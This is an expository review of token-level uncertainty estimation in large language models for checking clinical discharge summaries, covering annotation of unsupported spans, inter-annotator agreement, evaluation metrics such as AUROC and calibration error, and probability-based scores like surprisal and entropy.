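# Token-level uncertainty estimation in large language models and its use on clinical text

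## What a token-level uncertainty score is

Token-level uncertainty estimation uses the internal workings of a large language model to give each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) a number for how poorly founded it appears. One medical use is checking the summaries that patients take home from hospital, which language models can now draft from doctors' notes. Such a summary might say, "After the surgery, we transitioned you to oral oxycodone." Suppose the hospital record describes a switch to an oral drug after the operation, but names a different drug. The record then supports the surgery, the switch and the oral route, but not the drug's name. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence in its instructions to annotators, who mark the smallest run of words that must be replaced to make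 the statement correct, which in this case is only "oxycodone".

One uncertainty score for a whole summary would be of little use to its reader. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) presents a method for scoring clinical summaries token by token, and the summaries it studies average 113 words. If a method gave "oxycodone" a score of 0.90 and every other word 0.05, the document average would be 0.058, against 0.050 for a summary with nothing suspect in it. Reporting the highest score instead would flag the summary, but the reader would still have to check 113 words against a record that averages 552. Such warnings would also be frequent. In two annotated sets of 100 summaries, doctor-written summaries contain an average of 2.86 unsupported spans each and model-written ones 1.14. Those spans cover only 7.33% and 2.05% of the tokens, so nearly all the text covered by a document-level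 warning is supported.

### From a text to a probability for every token

A language model processes text as tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a long drug name may take several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). It then passes the vector through a stack of layers, 32 in that model and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. The hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer.

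Each layer changes the hidden state by adding to it, and part of what it adds comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. An attention head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one. The weights sum to 1, and the head adds a mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. In symbols, the weights are $a = \mathrm{softmax}(K^\top q/\sqrt{d})$, where $q$ is a vector computed from the current position, $K$ collects comparable vectors from all positions up to it, and $d$ is their length. A feed-forward network then adds an update computed from the current position alone. After layer $\ell$ the hidden state is therefore

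$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention updates} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

After its last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

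Teacher forcing runs the model over existing text without choosing new tokens. A program appends the finished summary to the record, runs the model over the combined text, and stores the next-token distribution at every position. One pass is enough because each position uses only itself and the text before it. The distribution stored at the word "oral" gives the probability that "oxycodone" comes next, given the record and the summary so far.

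The model that does the scoring need not have written the text, so it can score a doctor's summary as easily as a machine's. Older models such as BERT can predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, but teacher forcing supplies only the words before it. If the sentence went on to say what the oxycodone was for, that would not affect the probability of the drug name. Xiao and colleagues therefore call teacher forcing a pseudo-mask and concede that it is not equivalent to true masking. The distribution that predicted a token, which the model computes before taking the token in, is also different from the hidden state at the token's own position, which the model computes afterwards.

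### Five quantities with similar names

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (November 2026) point out in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that papers on this subject often use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions. For example, after "transitioned you to oral" a model may divide its probability among "oxycodone", "pain", "antibiotics" and "medication". This spread describes the model, so chart review cannot show it to be wrong. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that the output is correct, so it can be checked against outcomes. Of all the tokens that a method rates 90% likely to be correct, about 90% should be. The spread does not always indicate whether the output is correct, since a model may divide its probability among several acceptable wordings or concentrate it on one wrong drug.

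A statement can lack support in the source record and still be true. The patient may really have gone home on oxycodone, under an order in another part of the chart. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that unsupported statements in doctor-written summaries are common and usually not errors, because a doctor may include something that nobody documented, that appears elsewhere in the notes, or that changed just before discharge. A summary can also copy a mistake from the record, which makes the statement supported but false. Their scheme separates unsupported facts from contradicted ones (the summary gives a pacemaker rate of 50 and the record gives 40) and from statements that conflict with general medical knowledge, such as telling a patient with a newly diagnosed seizure to keep driving. Routine advice to take medicines as prescribed needs no support.

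The word "hallucination" conflates these. Liang and colleagues apply it to content that is factually incorrect or unsupported by the context, while Xiao and colleagues cite a proposal to reserve it for confident errors. A clinical summary needs to be checked for support in the supplied text, but most available methods are designed to assess correctness. Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 evaluate scores against correct answers and only 11 against support in a supplied text.

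Xiao and colleagues also insist that estimating uncertainty is fundamentally different from detecting hallucinations, because a model's confidence exists independently of any ground truth. This is fair for the signals they collect but less convincing for the score they report. They train their classifier on experts' marks on unsupported facts and test it against the same kind of marks, so its score is in effect an estimate of lack of support.

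Clinicians also write down their own doubt. In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. One example reports no evidence of a clot "to the lobar level", which leaves open a clot in the smaller branches. Another describes a defect that "may represent an embolus but could also be an artifact". Three radiologists sorted the reports by certainty, and 35 of the 173 in the final set fell into the "probable" group. With written guidelines, the radiologists agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), although referring clinicians often interpret such hedges inconsistently.

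The doubt in a phrase such as "possible pneumonia" is part of the text's meaning. If the record contains this phrase and the summary repeats it, the summary is fully supported, and a good support score should stay low on both words even if the model's predictions were widely spread after "possible". If the summary has only "pneumonia", it presents a suspicion as a finding. The error is the omission of "possible", but a token-level score can only flag "pneumonia", which does appear in the record.

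### Ambiguity and ignorance

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise that further training would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies this distinction to language. A model may have the answer and still spread its probability over several correct phrasings (aleatoric), or lack the answer and spread it over rival ones (epistemic). The usual formula, $H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x,\theta]\big] + I[y;\theta \mid x]$, splits the total entropy, or spread, into the average entropy under each plausible setting $\theta$ of the model's parameters and the amount by which those settings disagree. This requires many plausible versions of one model, and according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026),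 the disagreement term has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models, so researchers approximate it. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner left with just two hypotheses, that an event is certain and that it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between hypotheses, and close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. They also cite experiments across many estimation methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried much the same information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can move from one category to the other when the inputs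 change. In the oxycodone sentence, for example, no further training could settle which drug the patient received without the medication list, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, but adding the list to the model's input would remove it.

### Four places to read uncertainty

In their survey, Liang and colleagues sort methods by where each one measures uncertainty, rather than by the origin of that uncertainty. They identify four points in the model's computation, which they call lenses.

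The innermost level is the component update, which is what a single attention head or feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, together with the attention weights behind it. This level is the most detailed and the hardest to work with. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 heads and one feed-forward network in each of 32 layers, which makes 1,056 updates for every token. The second level is the hidden state, the running sum of those updates. The third is the next-token distribution, and the fourth is the distribution over meanings. To obtain the distribution over meanings, a program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer.

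Each reading can be computed from the one before it, but each step loses information. Summing the updates removes the record of what each component contributed, converting a hidden state into probabilities loses the vector's overall length, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. A score can recover only properties that are still present in the reading it uses. In one example from the survey, a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result, so the spread over meanings is small, yet the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. For a question of opinion, the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings, although the answers share one stance.

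The survey tested how much the inner readings add by training small classifiers to predict whether a model's short answer was wrong. The classifiers started with the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and inner readings were added one at a time. The test used 3,000 questions each from two trivia collections (TriviaQA and PopQA) and a multiple-choice exam set (MMLU). The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They give the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

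| Signals given to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gain is modest, and most of it comes with the hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results on TriviaQA range only from 0.882 to 0.900. The component updates may be more useful than the last row suggests, because the pooling loses the detail of individual heads. The experiment scores the correctness of whole short answers, which is quite different from finding one unsupported drug in a page of otherwise sound text.

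The four readings are not equally convenient for that job. Grouping by meaning needs sampled answers, which a finished note does not supply, and it scores whole answers rather than individual words. Token probabilities, hidden states and component updates are available at every position. Component updates also contain information about whether the model drew a word from the supplied text or from its training, which may be why almost all the methods in the survey that are aimed at contextual support use them. Hidden states and component updates require access to the model's internals, which in practice means using open models, while token probabilities are usable whenever a provider returns them.

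### Measuring how good a score is

One invented example can illustrate all the standard measures. A method scores ten tokens, two of which are unsupported. The unsupported tokens receive 0.8 and 0.4, and the eight supported ones receive 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank wrong tokens above right ones. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong tokens flagged against the share of right tokens flagged as the flagging threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong token scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the unsupported token scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

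AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported tokens that are flagged. In the ranking, the two unsupported tokens come second, where precision is 1/2, and third, where it is 2/3. Averaging these precisions, a common way to estimate the area, gives 0.58. The chance level equals the prevalence of unsupported tokens, meaning their share of all tokens, which is 0.2 here. AUPRC therefore depends on how rare unsupported tokens are, unlike AUROC. With BioMistral-7B, an open model with extra biomedical training, one version of the classifier by Xiao and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.89 on doctor-written summaries and 0.88 on model-written ones, while its AUPRC drops from 0.55 to 0.23.

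Neither measure depends on the actual values of the scores. Halve all ten and both stay the same. Calibration concerns the values: among tokens with a score near 0.3, about 30% should turn out to be unsupported. Expected calibration error sorts the $n$ scores into bins and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share wrong in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\,\big|.$$

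Splitting the scores at 0.5 puts two tokens in the upper bin and eight in the lower. The upper bin has a mean score of 0.85, and half its tokens are unsupported, so the gap is 0.35. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.2125, and 0.125 of its tokens are unsupported, so the gap is 0.0875. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the tokens gives a calibration error of 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.0875 = 0.14. Different bins would give a different result, so a calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing the binning rule.

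The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for an unsupported token and 0 for a supported one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A Brier score of zero is perfect. The ten tokens give 0.15, and more than half of that comes from the supported token with a score of 0.9. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so it helps expose a method that does well on only one. For example, a method that gave all ten tokens a score of 0.2 would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its scores could not be used to pick out suspect words. Its Brier score would be 0.16.

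## Deciding what counts as an error and labelling it

To train or test a token-level score, researchers need texts in which someone has already marked the errors. An annotator can count a word as an error because it is false or because the source record does not support it, and these two standards can disagree. Xiao and colleagues reproduce part of a summary that a doctor wrote for a patient admitted with double vision. It tells the patient to continue the "home dose of metoprolol and simvastatin", a heart drug and a cholesterol drug. The annotators marked the drugs as unsupported because the account of the hospital stay they were given mentioned neither. A doctor who writes "home dose" has presumably seen a medication list elsewhere in the chart, so the instruction is probably correct.

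Checking whether the record supports a statement is easier than checking whether it is true, because an annotator needs only two documents, whereas the truth about a patient may require evidence that nobody wrote down. But the result depends on how much of the chart counts as the record. To limit the reading, Hegselmann and colleagues gave their annotators only the Brief Hospital Course, the section of the discharge note that recounts the stay for other clinicians. On average, it is about a quarter as long as all the text before the patient's instructions. They acknowledge that using only this section probably inflated the number of unsupported facts in the doctors' summaries.

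Other researchers have used more of the chart. VeriFact-BHC, a dataset described by the trade outlet HLTH (2026), covers 100 patients and more than 13,000 statements, and at least three clinicians checked each statement against the patient's electronic record. The dataset labels whole statements, though, so it cannot show which word is wrong.

A yes-or-no label also treats a fact that is missing from the record the same as one that the record contradicts. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead grades each sentence of a discharge summary on a four-point scale. E1 means explicit support in the record, E2 indirect support (as when long-term metformin treatment implies diabetes), E3 no support, and E4 contradiction. The home metoprolol would be E3 if checked against the Brief Hospital Course alone, but might be E1 if checked against the whole chart.

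### The annotated discharge summaries

Xiao and colleagues train and test on two datasets that Hegselmann and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,793 de-identified notes from a Boston hospital. Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI contains 100 doctor-written summaries, drawn at random from admissions with a summary of at least 600 characters and a hospital course of at most 4,000, so it excludes stays with a long written account.

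Hallucinations-Generated-DI contains 100 model-written summaries of only 20 hospital courses, because five model set-ups each summarised the same 20. Xiao and colleagues split the dataset by pairs of record and summary, so the same hospital course can appear in both the training and the test portion. That could make results on this dataset look better than they would be for new patients.

The two "medical experts" who labelled both sets were sixth-year medical students in Germany, and both are authors of the paper. They had passed an examination equivalent to the second step of the US medical licence and were working in a hospital. After practising on 12 summaries they worked independently, then settled their differences by discussion. The doctor-written set took each of them 30 hours, plus six hours of discussion. They used eleven labels:

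| Label | Example from the guidelines | Doctor-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | A collarbone fracture absent from the record | 52 | 27 |
| Unsupported procedure | A filter placed in a vein | 19 | 4 |
| Unsupported medication | A dose of Coumadin when the record gives none | 34 | 10 |
| Unsupported time | "next 6 weeks" for wearing a sling | 35 | 2 |
| Unsupported location | "right" leg when the record gives no side | 29 | 12 |
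| Unsupported number | "second" metacarpal when the record does not specify the bone | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported name | A named hospital service | 18 | 5 |
| Unsupported word | A "drain" that the record does not mention | 76 | 44 |
| Unsupported other | Last resort | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicted fact | Aspirin 81 mg when the record has 300 mg | 15 | 7 |
| Incorrect fact | Permission to drive after a seizure | 0 | 0 |
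| **Total** | | **286** | **114** |

These totals amount to 2.86 spans per doctor-written summary (7.33% of tokens) and 1.14 per model-written one (2.05%). The doctors knew the patient and had the whole chart, while the models were given only the text that the annotators used for checking, so the doctors' higher rate does not show that they were less careful. Only 22 of the 400 spans contradict the record, so a classifier trained on them learns mainly to recognise facts that are missing from the record, whether or not they are true.

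The average of 1.14 also combines very different systems. Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 100 original summaries by doctors, produced 2.60 unsupported spans per summary. GPT-4, given five examples from which the annotators had removed the unsupported facts, produced 0.40. The two versions of Llama 2 wrote 40 of the 100 summaries and produced 83 of the 114 spans.

These models are now old, and newer ones may make different kinds of error. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had clinicians apply the same protocol to summaries by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Eight of the 29 spans they marked contradicted the record, a much larger share than in the original sets, though part of the difference may come from the change of annotators. Fine-tuning the model on clinicians' own summaries raised the number of marked spans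 from 29 to 57, presumably because the model learned to add the kind of detail that is available to a doctor but not to the model.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) distribute the data from *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* through PhysioNet, a repository for medical research. Users must be credentialed, complete a course in handling research data and sign a data use agreement. The files give the start and end character of each span and one of the eleven labels, so the labels do not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

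### Where a span begins and ends

Because the annotators marked only the words that needed replacing, each span depends on the record as well as the summary. In the oxycodone sentence, they marked only the drug name because the record described a switch to a different oral drug. If the record had described a switch to a drug that was not oral, the span would have been "oral oxycodone". If it had described no switch, the span would have been the five words starting at "transitioned". The word "oral" is therefore correct in the first case and an error in the other two.

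Each span contains one error, so two undocumented drugs joined by "and" become two spans. If a sentence can be marked in several ways, the annotators choose the way with the fewest errors and break ties by choosing the shortest spans. A span that mixes error types, such as a laboratory test and a bleeding risk that both lack support, is labelled "unsupported word", which helps explain why that label is the most common.

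Some of the rules are awkward for a token-level score. If a summary mentions an undocumented surgical team and the next sentence begins with "They", the annotators mark "They" as well. A detector must therefore flag an otherwise unsuspicious pronoun to get full credit. Other rules depend on medical judgement. If the record lists the blood thinner Plavix at 75 mg without a frequency, "daily" needs no support in the record because that is the common schedule, but a statement that a medication plan is attached does need support. Hegselmann and colleagues added both medication rules while the annotators were resolving disagreements about the 100 summaries, so the standard was still developing as they applied it.

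### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators often marked different words. The final labels contain an average of 2.86 spans per doctor-written summary. Both annotators had independently found 1.55 of these, and they had given the same type to only 0.99. Model-written summaries average 1.14 spans, of which both annotators had independently found 0.67.

Hegselmann and colleagues also report two formal measures of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.629 for the doctor-written set and 0.826 for the model-written set. They computed it on the number of spans per summary, so two annotators could agree perfectly on this measure while marking entirely different words. Overlap between the spans is more informative for a token-level method. They measured this with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall when one annotator's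 spans are counted as correct and the other's are scored against them. F1 was 0.479 for the doctor-written set and 0.440 for the model-written set, and it fell to 0.245 and 0.271 when the types also had to match.

Working alone, one annotator found 71% of the final spans in the doctor-written set and the other found 84%. Each also withdrew about 15% of their own marks in discussion. Even together, they probably missed some spans. We can estimate how many with a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, which is to capture animals twice and count how many are caught both times. The annotators found 202 and 239 of the final spans, with 155 in common, which suggests a total of 202 × 239 / 155, or about 311. Together they marked 286, so about 25 would remain unmarked. This estimate assumes that all spans are equally easy to find. Some are harder than others, so the true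 number is probably higher.

### Labels from a model with web search

Experts annotate too slowly to produce the thousands of examples needed for a large training set. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the annotator instead. The researchers started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions that call for detailed factual answers, and added LongFact++, which has about ten times as many questions on scientific and medical topics, famous people, research citations and court cases. Open models wrote long answers to the questions. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked names, dates, quantities, citations and similar entities in each answer.

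The annotating model labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and Obeso and colleagues count the last two as hallucinated. The labels are meant to reflect whether a claim is true of the world, but a true fact that is hard to find online receives the same label as an invented one. They discard any annotated span that does not match the answer word for word, in case the model has annotated text that the answer does not contain.

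The labels were checked in two main ways. In the first, a person independently verified 50 spans and agreed with the annotating model on 84% of them (95% confidence interval about 71% to 92%). In the second, a model rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors across 100 texts. The annotating model caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the unaltered entities it marked. Because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, the annotating model's error rates may be higher on ordinary model output.

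The method does not transfer directly to a hospital, since a web search cannot show which drug a particular patient took. A clinical version would have to give the annotating model the patient's chart. Hegselmann and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4 the hospital course and their own guidelines. With the best prompt, GPT-4 found 20.8% of the error spans in doctor-written summaries, and only 20.0% of the spans it proposed were correct. It found 57.1% of unsupported numbers but only 10.5% of unsupported words.

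### What wrong labels do to a detector

Random labelling mistakes weaken the training signal, but a larger training set can average them out. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because the detector learns to reproduce them. For example, if an annotator marked every claim it could not find online as an error, the detector would learn to flag obscure facts, and more data labelled the same way would reinforce this.

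In the Wikipedia test, Obeso and colleagues' annotating model correctly labelled every planted error it marked, but it failed to mark the other 175. In training, unmarked errors count as ordinary background text, so the detector learns to ignore them. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving tokens inside marked spans ten times the weight of other tokens. In testing, only marked entities receive a score, so a detector could overlook every unmarked error without losing any measured accuracy.

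False alarms by the annotator distort the measured AUROC. Suppose it marks 1,000 entities, of which 200 are really wrong. At the rates in the Wikipedia test it labels all 200 as wrong, along with 15.8% of the 800 correct ones, or about 126. Only 61% of the 326 entities labelled wrong are then really wrong. Consider a perfect detector, which always ranks a wrong entity above a right one. If the annotator's mistakes are random, the detector has no way to rank the 126 mislabelled entities above other correct ones, and it wins those comparisons half the time. Its measured AUROC is 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.81. More generally, if a share $a$ of the entities labelled wrong really are wrong, and all those labelled right really are right,

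$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + a\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

The best detectors that Obeso and colleagues trained on these labels reach an AUROC of about 0.90 on long answers, above the limit in this example. This may be because more of the entities in their texts are really wrong, or because the annotator raises fewer false alarms on ordinary answers. The detectors may also have learned some of the annotator's mistakes, which the test labels then count as correct. Only labels from a different source can distinguish between these explanations. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, the AUROC rose by about 0.01. This suggests that the choice of annotating model matters little, but the check is only partial because both models come from the same company and used the same instructions.

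The clinical sets are also small. A test portion of 20 model-written summaries contains only about 23 unsupported spans, so a few disputed labels can noticeably change a result.

### The same errors under two instructions

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the skill of the annotator. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They examined 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one consultation, a scribe wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, the skin cream that was prescribed. A language model searched every note for possible errors and flagged 5,898 as important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties. This process upheld 618 errors, and 31.3%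 of the notes contained at least one upheld error.

Fox and colleagues then took 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, and had one of the models review them again with different instructions. The original instructions were to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible case for doing so. The new instructions were to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note was filed, however minor. The model, evidence and settings were the same.

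| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of upheld errors by 69.7 percentage points, while changing the model under the strict instruction raised it by about eight points. The effect also varied by type of error. For complaints about text under the wrong heading, the full strict panel upheld 4.3% and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

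No answer key shows which standard is right. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, reviewed separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They endorsed 32 of the 33 errors the panel had upheld, but also all 13 it had rejected. This suggests that clinicians apply something closer to the lenient standard, although people given a list of possible errors may tend to agree with it. Fox and colleagues also cite work in which ten clinicians judged flagged errors and agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (a coefficient of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

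The prevalence of token-level errors therefore depends partly on how annotators choose to label them. Two competent teams could annotate the same notes, with one marking several times as many tokens as the other. Their AUPRC values would then have different chance levels, and probabilities calibrated to one team's labels would be miscalibrated for the other's.

### Drawing up a labelling scheme

A team that labels its own notes should first decide how much of the source record to check them against, since a fact missing from one section may appear in another. It should then write down the rule for marking spans, with worked examples that include cases where the correct span depends on the record. Storing spans as character positions lets the team use the same labels for models with different tokenizers. The team also has to decide whether a token that only partly overlaps a span counts as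 an error.

Even a short span can contain words that are not wrong. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002" the error may lie only in the final digits, so labelling all three words penalises a detector for correctly ignoring "born". One remedy is to count a span as found if any token in it scores high enough. Recording the whole claim around each minimal span also helps, because a reader checking "They" or "81" needs the rest of the sentence.

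Errors need a separate label for severity. In an invented case from Hegselmann and colleagues, Llama 2 described a pneumonia as "mild" and told the patient to take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Both are unsupported by the record, but only the metformin instruction could change the patient's treatment. Fox and colleagues use three grades: critical errors could plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting errors make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors have no plausible consequence. A physician who graded 20 test items without seeing the existing grades matched them on 70% and was never more than one grade away. This agreement is good enough to separate critical errors from peripheral ones, but not to rely on the distinction between neighbouring grades.

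A separate field should hold the relation to the record, with grades similar to the four that Ye and colleagues use. Keeping "indirectly supported" apart from "unsupported" lets a team calculate both a strict and a lenient error rate from one round of annotation. The two rates can differ greatly. In one product evaluation that Fox and colleagues cite, counting reasonable clinical inference as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

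Two people should independently label every note in the test set, without knowing which system wrote it, and then resolve their differences. The team should keep both the original and final labels, and report how well the annotators agreed on the spans themselves, not only on how many there were. If money is short, using one annotator does less harm in the training set than in the test set. Seethakantha and colleagues used two annotators for their main model but one for two smaller models, so the counts for the smaller models are less reliable. Models with access to the chart may be able to label much of the training data. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements from hospital-course summaries, though that figure is for whole statements, not span boundaries. Planting known errors in a few notes takes little effort and measures what any annotator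 misses, human or machine.

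## Scoring tokens from output probabilities

The simplest token-level scores use only the next-token distribution and need no labelled examples. They work well when the possible answers are few and distinct, as in a multiple-choice exam. In ordinary prose, the scores also vary with the choice of wording, and researchers have proposed several ways to remove this effect since 2023.

### The basic formulas

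Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given the record and the text so far, and let $y_t$ be the token that the text actually contains there. The surprisal of that token is

$$s_t = -\log p_t(y_t).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens that might have come next, weighted by their probabilities:

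$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The top-two margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. A small margin means that these two tokens are almost equally likely.

The energy score uses the logits $z_t(v)$ directly:

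$$E_t = -\log \sum_v \exp(z_t(v)).$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the energy is −2.41. Adding 5 to each logit lowers it to −7.41 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Energy therefore keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. Researchers usually treat high energy as a sign of unfamiliar input. A program needs the logits to compute energy and cannot recover it from log probabilities alone, because their exponentials sum to 1 and the formula would give zero at every position.

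Xiao and colleagues also compare a token's probability $p_t$ with those of its neighbours. They compute $(p_t - \bar p)/(\sigma + \varepsilon)$, where $\bar p$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding tokens' probabilities and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A word with a probability of 0.2 scores about −6 and stands out if its neighbours average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they average 0.3 with the same deviation, it scores about −1, and the whole passage is probably just in a style that the model predicts poorly. A plain window average instead smooths the scores, which helps to find a run of doubtful words but can hide a single wrong digit. For example, one surprisal of 4.61 among six of 0.1 gives an average of only 0.74.

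Entropy and the margin don't depend on which token actually appears in the text. This makes little difference when a model scores its own output, which consists mostly of tokens it gave a high probability, but a large difference when it scores text from another source. Suppose the record lists aspirin 300 mg but the note says 81 mg. The scoring model might give "300" a probability of 0.98, and "81" and "325" a probability of 0.01 each. The entropy is then 0.11 nats, but the surprisal of "81" is 4.61 nats. Surprisal is therefore the better starting point for checking a finished note against a record. Entropy helps to interpret it, since a surprisal far above the entropy means that the model gave a fairly high probability to a different token.

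### Settings that change the numbers

A program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, and the entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.04. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the effect on twelve open models that answer questions about images. On short answers, the highest token entropy in the answer had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1. The AUROC was 0.75 when they computed the entropy in an extra pass at a temperature of 1.

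Seifi and colleagues needed the extra pass because a model at a higher temperature may choose a different token, which changes every later distribution. The tokens in a finished note are fixed, so a program that uses teacher forcing can apply a temperature of 1 to the logits at each position. This takes less compute, but it differs slightly from the measurement they tested, because part of their signal comes from differences between the second answer and the first.

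Entropy also comes out too low if a program can access only the few most likely tokens. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) scores the steps by which a model turns clinical questions into database queries, and calculates entropy from the top five alternatives at each position. This gives a lower bound on the full entropy, which can be much higher. If five tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and another 500 have 0.001 each, the top five account for only 1.15 of the 4.61 nats. The error is greatest where the distribution is most spread out, such as before a name that could be almost anything.

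### From tokens to words

Readers need one score for a whole word or phrase, however many tokens it takes. The first piece of a long name often determines the rest, so a drug name might have three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how people use uncertainty displays, averages the log probabilities of a word's tokens and subtracts the exponential of that average from one. For this drug name, the exponential is 0.58, so the uncertainty is 0.42. Multiplying the three probabilities instead gives 0.196, and so an uncertainty of 0.80.

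Averaging log probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses this mean to score drug names, conditions and other entities that models extract from drug labels and radiology reports. The paper argues that one improbable token usually indicates an extraction error, and that such a token lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean, which would be 0.73 in the example. But the geometric mean still dilutes the uncertainty at the first token, especially in long names. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this dilution but penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, although none of them is suspect. Taking the lowest probability in the word avoids both problems but ignores all the other tokens.

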